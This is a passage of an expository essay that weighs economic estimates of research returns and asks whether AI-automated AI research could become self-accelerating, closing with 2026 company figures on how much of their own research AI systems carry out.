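Bloom and colleagues defined research productivity as the yearly percentage improvement in something divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers raise wheat yields by 2% a year, and a generation later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. To count researchers, they divided research spending by the average earnings of men with a degree. Money spent on laboratory equipment therefore counts as the number of people it could have paid at that average, and a less talented researcher who is paid below it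 counts as less than one.

The clearest case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper treats this as constant growth of roughly 35% a year from 1971 to 2014. Over that period, the research effort of chip companies and their suppliers grew 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

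The figure depends on whose research is counted. It is a factor of 8 under a narrow definition and 26 under a broad one. For Intel alone it is 347, mostly because Intel was so small in 1971, when it did 0.4% of the industry's research.

| What the research improved | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 6.8% |
| Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat | about 5% |
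| Survival from cancer and heart disease | about 5% |
| Sales and similar measures at individual firms | about 10% |
| Productivity of the whole US economy, since the 1930s | 5.1% |

The last row covers the whole American economy, where research effort grew 23-fold while the growth of productivity (output for a given amount of labour and equipment) slowed by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell overall, which means that inventing new technologies didn't fully make up for slower progress in existing ones. The blog Nintil mentions a follow-up that applied the same method outside the United States, with similar results.

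Bloom and colleagues count an idea as a percentage improvement, and they admit that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If ideas are counted in transistors instead, they became easier to find. A chip in 2014 had about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971, and the average researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many. This is the problem of scale again. Neither measure is wrong, but percentages are more useful for studying feedback because they show whether improvement keeps pace with effort.

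The paper also doesn't show that progress has slowed or must slow. Chips improved at much the same rate throughout because the industry kept expanding its research. *Draft for comment*, an online essay on whether harder ideas imply stagnation, says readers outside academic economics have often misinterpreted the paper.

### Can anyone measure discovery?

Much of science produces nothing as easy to count as yields or transistors. Chollet argues that science advances linearly, citing a survey that Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen described in *The Atlantic* in 2018. They asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. The scientists didn't rate later discoveries as much more important than earlier ones, although far more people and money had gone into science by then.

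Their survey is reasonable evidence that the best discoveries haven't become steadily greater, but much weaker evidence about how much scientists discover in total. The Nobel committees normally award one prize in each field every year, so if physicists made ten great discoveries in a year, most of them would be left out of the comparison. Computer science has no Nobel Prize, so the survey mostly misses its growth. Scientists also know what the older discoveries led to, while the most important uses of recent ones may be yet to come.

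Comparing pairs also gives only a ranking, as IQ scores do, and a ranking can't show whether progress follows a straight line.

### Crowding and depletion

Research productivity can fall for two reasons, and economists use a separate number for each. The first is crowding. If a laboratory doubles its staff overnight, some of the new people will duplicate work already under way. The second is depletion. People make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. Chollet's simulated researchers arrived one at a time, so they faced only depletion.

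Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, wrote both effects into one equation, which they took from earlier work by Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

A is the level research has reached, such as the efficiency of a program. I is the current research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. λ (lambda) measures crowding. When λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and when λ is 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. β (beta) measures depletion. When β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth that a given number of researchers produces.

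The research return ratio, r, is λ divided by β. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort and results have both grown steadily for a long time, r equals the growth rate of results divided by the growth rate of effort, so it can be estimated without separating crowding from depletion.

For chips, that shortcut gives an r of about 5 (35% divided by 6.8%), so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings in the number of transistors. For the US economy between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.4% a year and research effort by 5.2%, which gives an r of about 0.3. Bloom and colleagues' own method gives a similar figure, 0.32.

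Research productivity fell at similar rates in these two cases, by 6.8% and 5.1% a year, yet r is more than fifteen times as high for chips. When growth is steady, the fall in research productivity measures only how quickly the number of researchers has risen, not how much improvement they got in return. If an AI contributed to its own research, the strength of the feedback would depend on that return, so we can't tell from Bloom and colleagues' headline numbers whether it would be strong or weak.

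### What is r for software?

Erdil and colleagues had their best data for Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have recorded its progress since 2013. They measured how much less computing each new version needed to play equally well, counting a gain of about 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. Their measure of research effort was the number of tests the developers ran each day.

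They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which makes r about 0.83. Doubling the effort would speed up progress by 31%, while doubling the program's efficiency would slow it by 28%. If both doubled, the growth rate would fall by about 6%. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the data are also compatible with an r of 1.

The shortcut of dividing growth rates would have given 2.4 for Stockfish. It fails when growth hasn't settled into a steady pattern, and Stockfish made one sudden leap in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. The estimate of 5 for chips uses the same shortcut, so it may be far off too.

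For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a long period. They compared it with the number of people publishing papers in the field.

| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
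| Solving logical constraints | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

Most of these central estimates are above 1, which is roughly the level AI research would need to reach to speed up without more computers. But the ranges are wide, and only the one for logical constraints, which has the weakest data, excludes values below 1. Its two-year doubling time combines the usual figure for Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

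With one observation per field, the estimates also depend on what the researchers assumed beforehand. They started with a typical r of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5, then used each observation to narrow that range. This is a sensible way to use very little data, but one observation can't show whether the equation fits.

A more serious difficulty is deciding what counts as research effort. Researchers in computer vision had much more computing power in 2022 than in 2012, and they used it to run experiments. If the estimate counts only authors, it includes progress they could not have made on the computers of 2012, and so overstates the return to adding researchers alone. The chess estimate has almost the opposite problem, because it counts tests but not the people who thought of what to test. An AI company could quickly add artificial researchers but would find it harder to add computers,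 and none of these figures isolates what the extra researchers would achieve.

The evidence for the whole economy is weaker than 67 years of data would suggest. Productivity and research effort rose together so smoothly that Erdil and colleagues judged those years to be worth about three for separating λ from β. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the counted researchers had made no difference. That is possible even if research matters, because the people and spending in the data may not be the ones responsible for the growth. Bloom and colleagues abandoned a study of lighting because they similarly couldn't work out whose research to include. Generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to lower its price.

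Later work has mostly reused these estimates. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, starts with r at 1.25 for software and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in β. If λ stayed at the model's value of 0.4 and β ranged from 0.1 to 1, r would range from 0.4 to 4. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, concluded from such evidence that automated AI research could well overcome its own diminishing returns. Their conclusion has most of the same weaknesses, since nobody has yet observed AI researchers replacing human ones while everything else stayed fixed.

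### Do breakthroughs use themselves up?

The equation includes the number of researchers but not whether they all work on the same topics, which may also matter. Lu, Bao and colleagues examined this in 7.2 million computer-science papers published between 1990 and 2025 (*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, 2026).

They first measured how unevenly papers concentrated on particular keywords, on a scale from 0 (every keyword gets equal attention) to 1 (a single keyword gets all of it). The figure had been flat for decades, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017. Of the researchers who changed subfield during the whole period, 54% moved into AI.

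They then treated each noun in the papers' abstracts as an idea. An idea counted as active once at least ten papers had used it in each of two consecutive years, and stopped counting after three years below that level. New ideas multiplied after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer. Each time, the number of active ideas approached a higher ceiling than before and then fell, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The number already seems to be turning down in the era of large language models, though Lu and colleagues warn that they have too few years of data since 2022 to be definite about this.

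Lu and colleagues infer that a very successful breakthrough draws people away from the alternatives that might have produced the next one. That is plausible, but counting nouns is a poor way to measure progress in AI. Researchers once had different methods for translation, summarising and answering questions, each with its own vocabulary, and a language model now does all three. Many of the old terms could disappear because one method had succeeded so well. Language models also kept improving quickly during the years in which the study finds a decline in ideas about them. Lu and colleagues accept that concentrating on one approach can be efficient, and they did not measure the performance of AI systems.

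Their work may be more useful as a warning about crowding. Ten thousand people following one approach explore fewer than ten thousand directions, and copies of one AI model might crowd one another even more. That would give artificial researchers a lower λ than human ones, unless their ease of sharing results made up for it. We can't determine which effect would be larger from the estimates of λ based on chess and published papers.

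### Thorstad's fishing pond

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He makes the most direct case that depletion would stop such an intelligence explosion, comparing research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s.

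Thorstad considers the reply that AI would be better at research. He grants that it might cope more easily with the growing amount there is to learn, but argues that depletion is a feature of the problem, so it affects any researcher. He adds that even if productivity fell only slightly in each round of self-improvement, the losses would compound over many rounds and become very large.

Research does get harder as it progresses, whoever is doing it. But Thorstad explains in a footnote that declining research productivity is a claim about what fixed research inputs achieve. His argument leaves out that the inputs aren't fixed in an intelligence explosion, because each improvement to AI adds to the supply of research.

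In the case of Moore's law, one of his main examples, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before, which compounds, as he says, to an 18-fold increase over the period. But suppose the chips had done the research themselves, and each doubling of transistors had doubled the available research effort. That effort would have grown three-million-fold, while the effort required grew 18-fold. The outcome of such a loop depends on which of the two compounds faster.

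With the chess figures, research gets harder slightly faster than researchers improve. If research effort doubled whenever efficiency did, growth would be about 6% slower after each doubling. After ten doublings, Thorstad would be right that research productivity had fallen and growth had slowed, but efficiency would be about a thousand times as high and still growing at 56% of its original rate. These numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows whether the chess figures would hold for AI research or over such a range.

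He has a good answer to the example of the chips, which is that transistors aren't intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would claim that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Better software, however, could increase the supply of research without making AI researchers any cleverer. If a new method halves the computing an AI researcher needs, the owner can run two copies instead of one. The second copy is less useful if it duplicates the first one's work or lacks computers for its experiments.

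Thorstad also points out that many arguments for an intelligence explosion already assume that ideas get harder to find. He treats this as a concession, but it is at least as much a problem for him, because those models can still produce rapid growth. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) used Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.32 for the economy, which is far too low for better technology alone to supply all the research effort. But as in Hanson's growth model, extra output can also buy more machines, including AI researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling the stock of machines raised output by at least 60%. Hanson's deliberately conservative figure for that increase was about 70%.

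Erdil and Besiroglu say land, energy or regulation might hold growth back, and they give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for evidence that fast growth would last. A high r in the past doesn't guarantee that r will stay high after another thousandfold improvement, when ideas may be much scarcer. The estimate for computer vision covers about thirteen doublings, or a 10,000-fold gain in efficiency, which is a longer run than sceptics might expect. But it is a single average over ten years, so it can't show whether r was falling by the end.

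## When would AI research done by AI accelerate on its own?

An r above 1 has no dramatic effect while people do the research, because better results don't create more researchers. If AI did the research, better results would also increase the amount of research done. With r above 1, progress might then keep speeding up even if nobody added people or computers. Some economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. AI progress can also speed up because investors spend more, but that acceleration ends when spending stops growing.

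### From r to the feedback exponent

The equation for research effort gave the growth rate of A, the efficiency of an AI program. Multiplying both sides by A gives the speed at which it improves:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is research labour, which can now come from AI, and δ sets the overall pace. As before, λ measures crowding among researchers and β measures how quickly the easy discoveries run out.

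Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power, C. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that C can run, so L = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Since δ and C are constant, this is the basic feedback equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1.

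In the following example, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| p | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 3.5 years | 3.4 months |
| Time for all ten doublings | 20 years | 5.8 years |
| What happens later | each doubling takes 15% longer than the last | efficiency goes to infinity after 7.7 years |

Even with r at 0.75, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 20 years with no additional computers. An r above 1 doesn't necessarily cause a quick explosion, because the pace depends on the difference between λ and β rather than their ratio, r. If λ is 0.15 and β is 0.1, r is 1.5, but efficiency takes 29 years to reach infinity.

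In the model, the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence stays the same. Because an AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. However, the model also assumes that researchers need no extra computers for their experiments, which makes acceleration easier.

### Multiplying along a loop

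In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a more general model. They draw AI development as a diagram in which each arrow has an elasticity. You find a loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, and if there are several loops, you add their strengths.

In the most important loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. Suppose making algorithms 1% more efficient raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up algorithmic improvement by 0.25%. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.25, or 0.5. Earlier discoveries also affect later research directly, by giving it more to build on but leaving fewer easy discoveries to make. Suppose this second loop has a strength of 0.4. The total is then 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth rate slowly falls.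 If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.25 rose to 0.35, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate on its own.

This total is the feedback exponent p at one moment. In the simpler derivation, the direct loop contributes 1 − β and the AI researchers contribute λ, which add up to the same p as before.

Because the arrows in a loop are multiplied together, one weak arrow can make the whole loop weak. If a safety committee approved only ten experiments a month however many the AI proposed, more capable AI might hardly speed up research, and the total in the example would drop back towards 0.4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, contrary to Good's "unquestionably". Acceleration doesn't require full automation either, since people could keep doing some of the work as long as the total stayed above 1.

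### Is 9% enough?

Cunningham and colleagues quantified the condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They asked how much each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research to meet the condition.

They took r to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each been roughly tripling every year. When r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency does just to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. Doubling the computing power used to train a model is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI, and they assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Research effort therefore has to grow by about 15% per point, compounded continuously, to keep the growth rate steady.

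Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The best available comparison is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code, and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. There was little convincing evidence in early 2025 that AI made engineers more productive, but Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48%, but it needs to rise by 100%.

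Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from staff's impressions of their own work and covers engineering tasks, which are only part of research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true gain was twofold, each point corresponds to only about 4%.

But an average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of those eight would have been worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. The paper predicts that the value of a point will increase, noting that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

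The 15% is no more certain, because published estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the threshold recalculated for each of four estimates that the paper lists, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
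| 3-fold | initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | the whole process | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | the whole process | 2.1 | 7% |

If the last row is right, 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have begun to grow much faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster while efficiency grew at the same rate, r would be lower and the threshold higher. The calculation gives some reason to think that AI progress wasn't sustaining its own acceleration up to mid-2026, but it can't show how close it was to doing so.

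### Can researchers make up for missing computers?

In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out how AI could produce explosive economic growth and what might prevent it. They divided work into many tasks that can't easily replace one another. As machines take over some tasks, the output of those tasks becomes cheap and plentiful, and the remaining tasks limit how fast the economy can grow.

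Suppose a research project has 100 steps that each take a day. If AI does 90 of them instantly, the project still takes ten days, however clever the AI becomes. Automating half of the remaining steps would double the speed, and automating half of the rest would double it again. Progress could stay fast for years while people still did some of the work, as long as AI kept taking over more steps. If one step could not be automated, the speedup would stop once the project took a day.

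In AI research, the step people worry about most is running experiments on large numbers of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so they looked at how strongly the companies shifted towards it.

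Their first model treats all research computing power alike. When staff became 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee. This ratio, about 2.6, is the elasticity of substitution, and a value above 1 means more of one input can make up for less of the other. Extra AI researchers might make up for less computing power by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones.

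Their second model assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and that these experiments become more expensive as the models grow. The estimate then falls to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more large experiments.

The two results have very different consequences for a company whose computing power is fixed:

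- If researchers can replace computing power, progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple derivation.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work feeds the loop. With a share of one half, r has to be above 2, so the earlier example with r at 1.5 would slow down.
- If researchers can't replace computing power, lasting acceleration requires each discovery to make the next one easier. Human researchers alone could then have started an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

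The data aren't good enough to choose between the models. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess how much computing power went to research. They assumed it was always a third of what a company used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power that year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant ratio means that the number of large experiments never changed, and that number is one of the model's main inputs.

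The first result is also less secure than it looks, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently. They describe the results of their checks as similar, even though this change moved the result from above 1 to below it.

An elasticity slightly below 1 might not constrain research much in practice, though. If labour and computing power start out equally important and AI labour then becomes unlimited, research effort can at most double with an elasticity of 0.5, rise 16-fold at 0.8, or rise 512-fold at 0.9. Research effort is still capped in each case, but at 512 times its present level, a shortage of computing power would hardly be noticeable.

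A shortage of computing power could also make the discoveries themselves less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that recent algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. In their extreme example, better algorithms help only up to the level of computing power available to use them. If a company stays at 10 units of training power, its AI improves as algorithms go from 1 to 10, then stops improving even if the algorithms reach 1,000.

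They also suggest why this might not be permanent. Companies may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to do them. Academic laboratories have less computing power, and to some extent they already look for methods that work well in small training runs. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed set of computers would have the same incentive.

### Acceleration in part of the work

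AI will probably help more with some parts of AI development than with others, and this could cause what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power. If AI makes one process 100 times as efficient and can't improve the other, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Training becomes almost twice as efficient, but even if the first process then needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50. A company might easily mistake such a spurt for the beginning of an intelligence explosion while it lasted.

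Spurts also end when a process reaches a natural limit. Software that already uses chips at 50% of their capacity can become at most twice as fast, however many AI researchers work on it. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

An acceleration could also last but remain narrow. AI most easily learns tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster. Those skills might be enough to keep improving algorithms, even if the same systems improved only slowly at running a business or treating patients, because the loop only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. They accept, however, that a narrow system might discover something that made AI better at nearly everything, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

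### Adding chips and money

The calculation with 15% and 9% leaves out computing power bought with AI's earnings. More capable AI brings in revenue that companies spend on chips, and AI can also help design better chips. These feedback loops add to the one in software.

Several feedback loops can accelerate together even if none would alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and chip progress by 0.3%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Either would slow down if the other stood still, because 0.8% is less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, so both accelerate.

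In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition for explosive growth in such networks, which is that the technological and economic loops together overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors made growth go to infinity within six years.

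If software alone is already near the threshold, as an r of about 1 suggests, automating a small part of the rest of the economy could be enough to push the total over it.

The simulation assumes that AI can do all software research, which is the hardest step, and doesn't predict when that will happen. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. The same condition applied to the project with 100 steps. Much of the disagreement is about whether automation would be fast enough.

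World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition in everyday terms: each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output. This is helpful but slightly misleading, because a dollar that always returned $1.10 would produce steady growth, like a savings account. For growth to explode, the return must hold up or increase as the economy grows, and the money must come back sooner and sooner.

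The main difficulty with the economic loops is how long they take. Forethought's earlier paper *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gave odds of about 50% that software alone could sustain acceleration, 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips alone. Producing more chips has the best odds, but it requires new factories. A company can start using a better training method as soon as it has tested it, but it may wait years for a new plant.

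The models also tend to assume that companies with more money can readily add more computers. In the United States, local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Growth in spending might also reach a limit, since no industry can keep tripling its budget for long without outgrowing the economy.

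Links between companies can have the same effect as links between software and chips. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI progress, like the one for an epidemic. It compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. When the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. Burtsev shows that an industry can be above 1 even if every company would be below 1 on its own, because a discovery at one company improves the tools of another, whose discoveries then help the first.

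Hanson could largely accept this kind of intelligence explosion. He doubted that one project would pull ahead because of leaks and sales between firms, but here they make the acceleration possible. A company that kept everything secret might drop out of the feedback loop and slow down.

### Why growth would probably stay finite

In the basic feedback equation, any p above 1 makes ability infinite by a certain date. Ord argues that this is partly an artefact of the mathematics, because the equation lets every tiny improvement help with the next one immediately. In practice, researchers have to think of a method, test it, train a new system with it and put that system to work before it can help with the next improvement. The time this takes is called the generation time.

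Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and each loop adds the square of its current ability. Its ability reaches 2 after one loop, then 6, 42 and 1,806, and is above ten trillion after six loops. If each loop takes at least a month, ten years contain at most 120 loops, so its ability would be enormous but still finite. The continuous version of the same rule, with p at 2, reaches infinity when the first loop would finish.

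To reach infinity by a certain date, the system must complete infinitely many loops in a finite time, so the loops have to keep getting shorter. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an example in 1985. If computers did the work of doubling their own speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so the computers would be infinitely fast by then.

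But the time per loop can shrink towards zero without the system ever completing infinitely many loops in a finite time. If the loops take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length has no limit. The system completes about 12,000 loops in the first ten years.

Ord proves that AI would improve without limit in a finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. The gains don't have to increase. They could be 1 each time, or even shrink from a half to a third to a quarter and so on. But even enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. How fast the generations shorten therefore matters most, although discussions of an intelligence explosion usually concentrate on the size of the gains.

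Ord doubts that the time taken by the whole loop could shrink towards zero, but some parts of it can be very quick. An AI agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, though it would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Better initial training takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. AI could shorten each of these steps, but probably not without limit.

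Burtsev finds a similar limit at finite speeds. Suppose each development cycle takes six months and multiplies the effect of an improvement by 1.5. The effect can then grow at most 2.25-fold a year, however much research a company does in parallel. To go faster, the company would have to shorten the cycle or get more out of each one.

The likelier extreme, then, is growth that keeps accelerating for a time without heading for infinity. The standard equation barely allows this, because any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in it. But if each loop takes a fixed time, growth follows this pattern whenever larger abilities bring more than proportionally larger gains.

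### Four phases

Ord thinks it quite plausible that each loop improves ability by a constant proportion while the length of a loop falls to some minimum. In the table, which uses illustrative numbers, each loop improves ability by half, and AI gradually cuts the length of a loop from a year to a month.

| Phase | Length of a loop | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| People do the research | 12 months | 1.5-fold |
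| AI takes over more of it | falls from 12 months to 1 | rises from 1.5-fold to 130-fold |
| AI does all of it | 1 month | 130-fold |
| Ability approaches a ceiling | 1 month | falls towards nothing |

The growth rate rises only in the second phase. In the third, progress is exponential, though extremely steep, and in the fourth it levels off, forming an S-curve. Someone who extended the trend from the second phase would predict infinite progress, overestimating the pace in the third phase and missing the limit in the fourth.

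This sequence partly fits Chollet's view, since progress levels off. But two years in the third phase would multiply ability by nearly 17,000 if the ceiling were high enough. A limit on generation time rules out infinite growth, but growth can still be fast, and a month is very little time for a government to respond.

### What a measurement could settle

Ord warns that nobody can tell from returns over a limited period whether growth is heading for infinity. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, ability never becomes infinite, though the first few months might look like the start of an infinite explosion. Weak returns today could also give way to much stronger ones later. We can't know the rest of the curve without assuming a particular equation.

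This seems to count against Cunningham and colleagues, who call estimating the feedback and extrapolating when it might pass 1 arguably the most important empirical task in the field. But they mostly want to know whether AI progress is speeding itself up now, and they accept that such an acceleration might not last. That local question may well be the more urgent one for people living through the acceleration. Growth that starts at 10% a month and rises by ten percentage points each month multiplies ability about 310 times in the first year, even though the curve stays finite.

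Even the local question is hard to answer, because small errors near the threshold change the result. The required gain ranges from 7% to 18% per ECI point depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress alone. Benchmark scores don't help much. Burtsev points out that a company can make rapid progress simply by spending more, even with a reproduction number well below 1, while a company that has just passed 1 may at first look no different from before.

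Better data would narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and how much of the research AI does. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both, which would be an easy way to find out how far the two can replace each other. Ord wants companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and for the later training that rewards correct answers. A fall in those times from months to weeks would be a clearer warning than another good benchmark score.

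## What do measurements of AI research show so far?

In 2026, AI companies began publishing more about how they use AI in their own research. News reports on these figures often confuse how much of the work AI does, how much faster people work with its help, and whether AI is improving faster as a result. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of their working time writing code, and AI starts writing 100% of it. The researcher then gets through only about 1.7 times as much work. If half the time on every project is spent waiting for experiments to run, the projects go only 1.25 times as fast.

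### How much of the work does AI do?

By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic thinks the figure is conservative because it counts only the lines it can trace to Claude. But counting lines gives routine code the same weight as code that took weeks of thought.

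Anthropic has since tried to measure AI's role across its research and development, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

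IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how people carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude grader then assigned the levels.

The jump to 26% also depends on where the scale's categories begin and end. A slight improvement in models could lead researchers to stop giving AI close direction on a quarter of their tasks. The share of tasks that AI leads would then rise from zero to a quarter, even if AI were doing only a little more of the work than before. The figure is stronger evidence of looser supervision than of a 26-fold increase in AI's contribution.

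OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. This figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. People stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

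Both companies are reporting on themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases like these.

### Research with and without a score

AI agents can do very well at research when people have already chosen the problem and how to score the result, as in an Anthropic experiment from April 2026. Claude agents had to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing, but their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

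Agents have done less well at open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions from unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and researchers may be especially strict when judging someone else's work on their own question. Still, an index of who does the work would probably have rated both projects as highly automated, despite the rejected results.

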